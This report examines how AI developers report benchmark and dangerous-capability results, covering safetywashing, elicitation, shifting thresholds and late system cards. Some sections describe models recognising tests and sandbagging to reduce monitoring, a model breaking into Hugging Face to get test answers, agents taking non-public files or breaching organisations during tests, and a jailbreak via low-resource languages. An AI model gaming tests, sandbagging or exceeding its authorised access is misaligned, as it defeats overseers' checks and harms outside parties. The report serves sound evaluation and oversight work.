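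Developers reported seven of the scores themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used a figure from another tester that Mistral endorsed.) On average, the seven self-reported scores were 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the data are about as consistent with slight inflation as with none. They rule out inflation on the scale of the o3 episode, at least for these models on this benchmark.

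For each developer, Epoch checked only the best model it had results for. GPQA Diamond also gives developers less choice in how to run it than the tests described above, because the model answers multiple-choice questions and doesn't play a long game or use tools. A developer could still have let its model answer each question many times and reported the most common answer, but Epoch found no evidence of that.

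Epoch's reruns support the published scores but can't reveal contamination, just as California's laboratory couldn't detect Volkswagen's emissions cheating by repeating the official test.

### Settings to look for beside a score

A reader who wants to know what a score means, or to compare it with another one, needs the following details:

- The exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it.
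- The version of the benchmark, how many of its problems the test covered, and whether the developer could see them beforehand.
- The effort setting and the cost, since a very expensive result may not be available in practice.
- The harness, including any tools and what the model could remember from one step to the next.
- The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best of several.
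- How the testers looked for cheating, and how they counted the runs in which they found it.
- The margin of error.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could stop publication.

GPT-6 Astra got its lower score, 62.7 per cent, on the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3, running at maximum effort in ARC Prize's Standard harness at a cost of $26,098. ARC Prize gives no margin of error, so a reader can't tell how much the score would change if ARC Prize ran the test again.

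## Dangerous-capability tests, where a low score is the convenient one

On ARC-AGI-3 a developer wants the higher of two possible scores, but on a dangerous-capability test the lower one is usually more convenient.

To decide whether a model is below a capability threshold, a developer chooses tests, tries to elicit the model's full ability, compares the scores with a cut-off, and judges the evidence as a whole. It then publishes a report. At each of these five steps, it can reach a convenient answer without making a false statement.

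### Choosing the tests

In April 2025 OpenAI's system card for o3 reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

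*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version of the test may have reached its limit, so a better model could no longer score higher. OpenAI had said which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Even so, a reader of the system card would have concluded, probably wrongly, that o3 was no better at this work than o1.

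A developer can also report tests that are called safety benchmarks but mostly measure a model's capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains.

### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score. They based the score on 12 ability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that differed most between models. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

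They then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

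| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around a model's refusals | −0.31 |
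| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from tests of ability. The table includes GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are hard to tell apart from ability tests.

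Their analysis of calibration explains how it can arise. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

$$E\big[(a(c) - c)^2\big] + E\big[a(c)\,(1 - a(c))\big],$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $a(c)$ is the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model always claims to be 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another claims 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. A developer could advertise the second model as more aware of its own limits when it merely knows more.

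A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But the developer can't cite the improvement as evidence of safety work, because training a larger model would have produced it anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Later work suggests that such correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between 21 models' ability and their safety on a measure of misaligned behaviour. Adding 19 newer models changed the correlation to −0.16, which chance could easily produce. Models of similar ability from different companies had different safety scores, so safety apparently depends on more than ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety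 benchmarks measure different things. It warns that combining them gives extra weight to any behaviour that several of them cover, so a developer could raise an overall safety score by adding more tests of whatever its model already does well.

Weapons tests are poorly suited to safetywashing because a more capable model looks more dangerous on them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is unable to design a weapon. A developer with a very capable model can therefore expect an inconveniently high score, unless the testers fail to bring out what the model can do.

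### How hard the testers try

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds. It admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the results are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Its examples are chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts.

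Omitting best-of-N can lower the score substantially. If a model succeeds at a task in 20 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Which figure better measures the danger depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, but a novice trying to grow a virus may not know which of ten answers is right.

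Anthropic said it had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The extra time can improve the tests, but a model can also go longer without being tested.

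According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 system card describes evaluation results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". On that reading, a low score never proves that a model lacks an ability.

### The version that refuses

Before release, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A low score from the finished product can mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that its safeguards blocked them. The difference matters because people get around safeguards by rewording a request, training the model further, or stealing a copy from before the developer added them.

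Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but reported no results with safeguards on, while Google reported only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5. Meta said in a single sentence that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

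Bowen and colleagues tested four models on weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, to show what two sets of results can reveal.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
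| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o refused far less often. Judged by refusals alone, o1 would have looked as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it would be the more dangerous of the two if someone got past its safeguards. These comparisons are rough because the team had no access to versions without safeguards and used the chemistry questions as a substitute. A developer has such versions and could test them directly.

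Publishing full results from tests run before safeguards are added could help an attacker identify which model is most worth breaking into. As a minimum, Bowen and colleagues would accept a statement of whether the model exceeded thresholds that the company had set in advance. They also want government institutes to be able to test the unprotected models themselves.

### Where the cut-off lies

A score of 60 per cent on a biology test means little until someone says what score would be worrying. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini turned out to have beaten the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.)

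It also matters when the developer sets the cut-off. A developer that sets it after testing, or redefines a threshold as its models get close, has the kind of freedom that pre-registration takes away from drug companies.

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in a new version of its policy. The remaining threshold was much higher, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

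Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The table compares *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Stand in for a scarce specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world |
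| Potential damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

The new wording requires more ability and less damage, so a model could cross either version of the threshold without crossing the other. Anthropic says it made the change, in May, to more closely track the threat it is worried about. That may well be right, since "significantly help" is vague. Outsiders can't check whether the change altered the verdict on any model, because they would need the results Anthropic had at the time. But Anthropic dates its revisions and publishes most of them with the changes marked, whereas GSK never handed over its analysis plan for Study 329.

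### Judgement, and Anthropic's new policy

When a model passes nearly every test, the developer's own experts have to judge the risk. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing version 3.0 of its policy that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because passing such tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon in practice. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

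Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It says it has responded to such doubts by adding the safeguards anyway, and in May 2025 it turned on its stricter set, known as ASL-3.

Crossing a higher threshold would have had much more serious consequences for Anthropic. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic promises to follow only in some circumstances, such as when its competitors do. The new version instead requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed.

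Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It adds that governments had done less than it hoped and that a single company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing it could have forced a pause. Soviet managers with impossible quotas were in a similar position, and many reported that they had met the plan.

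Critics doubt that the new policy is worth more than the old one. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now put no faith in any developer's safety promises. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might use the change as an excuse to weaken them. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

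Still, they came to see the change more favourably. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, and they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

The argument about incentives seems right but incomplete. If crossing a threshold has milder consequences for a company, the company has less reason to deny it, but for the same reason the admission now does less to protect anyone. A company can state in a Risk Report that a danger is unacceptably high and still defend releasing the model. Much therefore depends on whether governments or customers act on these disclosures.

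### What three model reports left out

Reed and colleagues examined how much developers tell readers about their chemical and biological tests by comparing three reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. The reports, from the spring of 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with people or another baseline, and interpretation of the results.

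The companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one report or another, but no single report came close to meeting that many. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. On the virology test, Google DeepMind was the only company to give margins of error and the only one to omit human scores.

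None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Three of these omissions make it especially hard to check a claim that a model is below a threshold:

- **An example question.** Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so a reader can't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.
- **A full account of the elicitation.** Without it, a reader doesn't know whether a low score reflects the model or the testers.
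- **The results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic gave a threshold for each test, but did not say what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher level of risk.

Companies may have good reasons for some of these gaps, such as not wanting to help attackers or rivals. Reed and colleagues suggest a developer could black out the sensitive parts of an example question and show the full elicitation details to an independent party who could publicly vouch for them.

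The comparison covers three reports written before STREAM existed, and all three graders helped write that standard. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They chose relatively detailed reports, because other developers either had no report or had one with too little about these tests to compare.

### Developers that reported the inconvenient answer

Developers sometimes find that their models reach the threshold. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in the company's own tests.

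Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model had reached one weapons threshold and had not reached another.

These cases suggest that companies don't always find a way to report the convenient answer. Shelving a finished model costs money and lets competitors catch up. The Astra rating is weaker evidence of candour, because it can also advertise the model to customers who want help finding flaws in their own systems, and OpenAI still released Astra within days. Anthropic also gives up less than it used to when it admits that a model has reached a weapons threshold, because its plan for both of its current chemical and biological weapons thresholds is to maintain or extend the kind of protections it has had since 2025.

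Outsiders know OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra but little about the evidence for it, such as how often the model overstepped its limits and whether earlier models did better on the same tests. The decision also followed public incidents involving OpenAI's agents, when releasing another unreliable model would have been unusually risky for the company's reputation. It may therefore reflect that scrutiny more than OpenAI's usual practice.

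The admissions also don't show how many inconvenient results developers have withheld, because outsiders have no list of every test to compare with the published ones. Turner's team had such a list for antidepressants.

Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 reached one threshold is fairly safe to accept, because the company had little to gain by exaggerating the danger. Its finding that the model did not reach the other deserves less trust, because it depends on the choice of tests, the elicitation and the judgement of Anthropic's staff.

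### Models that recognise a test

Even if a developer elicits carefully and publishes everything, the model's own behaviour can make the score misleadingly low. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic says its models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. This is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

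A model that knows it is being observed may act better than usual in a test of behaviour, but it may deliberately underperform in a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari, the report says that a model could do this because people had told it to or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected a test, but a model could learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

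Suppose a developer thinks it is an even bet that a model has some dangerous ability. Its tests detect the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is there, and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 10\%.$$

If half of the models with the ability recognised the tests and hid it, the tests would detect it only 45 per cent of the time, and a model with a clean result would still have a 37 per cent probability of having the ability. The probability after a positive result would change much less, falling from 95 to 90 per cent. Evaluation awareness therefore mainly weakens findings that a model is below a threshold. Publishing the full details of the test doesn't fix this, because the developer may not know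 that the model was holding back.

Anthropic is trying to make its tests harder to recognise by basing scenarios on real records of work inside the company. It also plans to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that a test missed, but only once people are using the model, and a developer needs to know whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. Monitoring the model's use inside the company first would help, provided the model doesn't also recognise the monitoring.

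## Safety reports that came late, thin or not at all

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted by SSTI, an American non-profit that covers science policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

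The companies also promised that the reports would cover safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They had to include dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

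The promise set no deadline, and its scope was ambiguous. According to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, it covered models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "currently" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered, but if it means the day a model comes out, a company has to report only on models more powerful than any already on the market.

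In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, signatories would "provide public transparency" on how they carried out their other safety commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with their home governments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks. None of this clearly requires a report for each model, so a missing system card breaks the 2023 promise more plainly than the Seoul one.

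### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". If so, the 2023 promise covered the model on either reading, but Google published no system card with it.

Google said that this was an experimental version and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available, but the public could already use the model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn found that Google had still published nothing. It also hadn't told them whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British one earlier versions of Gemini. They suggest this may have broken the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders.

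Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. The card was six pages long and said little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version on 28 April. Reed and colleagues compared three companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, and Google's met the fewest criteria.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The letter had no legal force. Because the commitments set no deadline for a report and name no one to rule on disputes, both sides could maintain their positions.

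### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had been similarly late. On 2 February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, the day it opened the product to other paying customers. The first subscribers could therefore use the system for three weeks before they could read about its risks, though releasing in this order is defensible if the first group is small and the company is still testing.

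OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It said the model was not at the frontier and so didn't need one. Skipping the card fits the narrow reading of the 2023 promise, because OpenAI already had stronger models. It breaks the promise on the broad reading, because GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which is part of the promise's baseline. A model can also bring new risks without being the strongest, for example by being cheap enough for many more people to use.

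xAI had not made the 2023 promise. When it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, Musk presented it as the most capable model in the world, but there was no system card. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

### What 186 release reports covered

These four cases attracted attention because they looked bad, so they can't show how common late or thin reporting is. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models to 183 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate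 content.

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for not mentioning it, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result without enough detail about the method, and 3 for a result that a reader could properly interpret. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.72, while outsiders' averaged 2.62.

The method partly explains the gap. The team found outside studies by searching for work on these seven topics, so a study that ignored a topic wouldn't have come up in that search, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out. The comparison shows that outsiders who study these questions describe their work well, but not that they cover each model more fully.

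Changes within one company are more informative. Adding up the seven scores for some of Google's and Meta's main models gives these totals, out of a possible 21:

| Google model | Total | Meta model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (May 2023) | 17 | Llama 2 (July 2023) | 10 |
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | 9 | Llama 3 (April 2024) | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 (March 2024) | 10 | Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | 5 |
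| Gemini 2.0 (December 2024) | 1 | Llama 4 (April 2025) | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 (July 2025) | 5 | | |

Gemini 2.5 got 3 of its 5 points for privacy. Meta kept a full 3 points for environmental costs with Llama 4, even though reporting on that topic fell sharply across the industry after mid-2023.

Across all developers, the average score per topic at release fell from 0.73 for models released in 2022 to 0.58 in 2023, 0.55 in 2024 and 0.42 in the first nine months of 2025. The quarterly average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since early 2022, then rose to 0.66 in the third. The third quarter included only 11 models, so it is too early to call this a recovery. The study left weapons and hacking tests out of its counts, so it offers little evidence about them.

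### What 101,843 scores came with

A developer can publish a score without the information readers need to interpret it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that collects results from public databases and leaderboards, recognises different names for the same model, and checks each record for missing information. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

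Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were usually the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature setting, which controls how random the answer is. For tests in which a model uses tools to work through a task, every record also lacked the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run.

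The survey had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. These figures probably overstate how secretive developers are, because the survey may count a setting such as temperature as missing if the developer gave it only in a system card and the database that copied the score left it out. But a reader who finds the score in that database won't see the setting either.

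For 98.2 per cent of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the survey used the same threshold however many questions a benchmark had. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond came much closer to the published scores, but that benchmark has few settings to vary.

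The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether reporting is getting better. The field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for every benchmark.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions since 2023. The questions range from the source of the training data to whether the company tested the model's risks before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM got 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14.

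The editions aren't directly comparable, which makes the large fall hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced many of the questions and raised the standard for others. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30 per cent did in 2025, so the team had to gather the information on six companies itself. The high average for 2024 had depended on companies' own reports, which included information they had never published before.

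Harder questions should lower every company's score, but the changes varied widely. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. IBM and the business software company Writer gained. Meta submitted its own report in both years, so not taking part can't explain its drop. Some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it didn't do so in 2025.

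Testing is one of the better-covered subjects in the index. Most companies publish evaluations of both ability and risk, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not rule out contamination in any of the sampled companies' scores.

### Reports in 2026

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, looked at early September's releases, which included new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They write that most models now have some combination of benchmark results, safety tests and a system card. They had trouble comparing the models because the companies often run different tests, or run the same benchmark with different tools and settings.

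How much a report contains still depends on the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*) found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones and doubted that its tests would have revealed a new danger. He proposed that every company run every test that any of them runs. This would stop companies from leaving out tests on which their rivals did better, which is one kind of selective reporting, but it would also give them all the same fixed targets to train towards.

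*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75 per cent had fields about safety. Models with more downloads had no fuller documentation than the others, as measured by the number of words in their cards related to known risks. This measure is crude because a card can mention a risk without reporting a test.

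In at least one field, a developer published evaluation details without waiting for its competitors. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that makers of software for detecting child sexual abuse images published almost nothing about how well it worked. In November, OpenAI released an image classifier for this purpose with a model card that described its evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card as a rare move in a secretive field. If the unravelling argument holds here, competitors should now come under pressure to publish their own results.

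### What a missing report tells a reader

Under the unravelling argument, a reader should treat a missing report as a sign of bad results. One of the argument's conditions is that the reader knows there are results to withhold. This condition held for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because Google and an adviser to xAI had said that tests had taken place.

The other conditions are doubtful. Outsiders can't easily check a weapons test, because they lack the questions and a version of the model without safeguards. Customers also don't seem to penalise silence, since popular models on Hugging Face don't have fuller cards than other models. The transparency index scores are further evidence of this. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom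 of the ranking but have little to gain from being near the top.

Haste weakens the inference further. Suppose that one developer in five has a result it would rather hide, and that such developers publish late 60 per cent of the time. If the others are late only 20 per cent of the time, the probability that a late report hides something is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 43\%.$$

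If intense competition makes the others late half the time, the probability drops to 23 per cent, barely above the reader's initial assumption of 20 per cent. Widespread lateness therefore protects any developer that has something to hide.

Some developers have explained why companies leave things out of their reports. In September 2025 Reuel, Ghosh and their team interviewed model developers anonymously. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that companies play down bias in the current political climate, and often run bias evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product or is required by regulation.

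Other interviewees said that some of the topics have no good tests and that small organisations lack the staff to invent them. One non-profit couldn't work out its environmental impact because the company that rented it computers wouldn't say where they were. The interviews were too few to show which reasons are most common. But environmental reporting was fairly good before it collapsed, so a lack of methods can't be the main reason it is absent now.

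Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason to leave out a model's size or the source of its training data, because those details could help a rival. It is a weaker reason to leave out a statement that the model fell below a danger threshold, which seems less likely to tell a rival anything useful.

### What evaluators may rightly keep back

The Canadian government has published guidance on this question as part of an international series on AI testing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the country's industry department) recommends openness by default and names three things that an evaluator may need to withhold:

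- **Hazardous test material**, such as questions and answers about how to make a weapon.
- **Methods of attack**, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would also instruct criminals.
- **Part of the test set**, so that developers can't train on it.

An evaluator who withholds hazardous questions should still explain how experts wrote and checked them, and could invent similar but harmless examples. Under the same guidance, the public may get a summary, while governments and other trusted bodies see more, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the model. Whatever the audience, evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest.

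Remedies for the two problems in published results can conflict, because publishing a whole test lets readers judge whether it was fair but also makes it easier to game. ISED suggests that an impartial outside body hold back some of the questions and compare a model's scores on the secret and public parts. It adds that the secret part would have to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

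All three exceptions concern details of how a test works. They can justify redacting a paragraph or replacing a real question with an example, but not withholding the whole report for weeks after a launch. Commercial secrecy isn't one of the exceptions, although the Seoul commitments allow it.

### A government study that stayed unpublished

Public bodies also withhold results, even though they have no model to sell. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an October 2024 exercise by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes guidance on AI risk, and the company Humane Intelligence. About 40 researchers spent two days at a conference in Virginia trying to make AI systems misbehave, including Meta's Llama and a program that generates video avatars.

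The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when someone asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They also tried out NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to apply.

NIST never published the finished report. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee, also anonymous, said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. One participant suspected hostility to the study's links with diversity policy, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The motive remains uncertain because WIRED's sources were anonymous and both NIST and the Commerce Department,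 which oversees it, declined to comment.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing. NIST may have had good reason to withhold the 139 methods, but it could still have published how many there were, which kinds of safeguard had failed, and which of its own risk categories the testers couldn't use.

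## The test incidents of 2026 and when the public learned of them

The companies' 2023 promise to the White House covered only models they released. In 2026, models still in training or testing got into other organisations' computers. The developers never planned to release some of these models, so no system card was due for them. Outsiders learned of the incidents when a developer, a victim or a third party chose to disclose them.

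In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending took non-public files from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test, a case of reward hacking. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google confirmed, after a newspaper report, that three companies' systems had been entered during a test in May. Meta reported a similar incident months after it happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

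| Incident (developer) | Date of event | Developer learned | Those affected were told | Public learned | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
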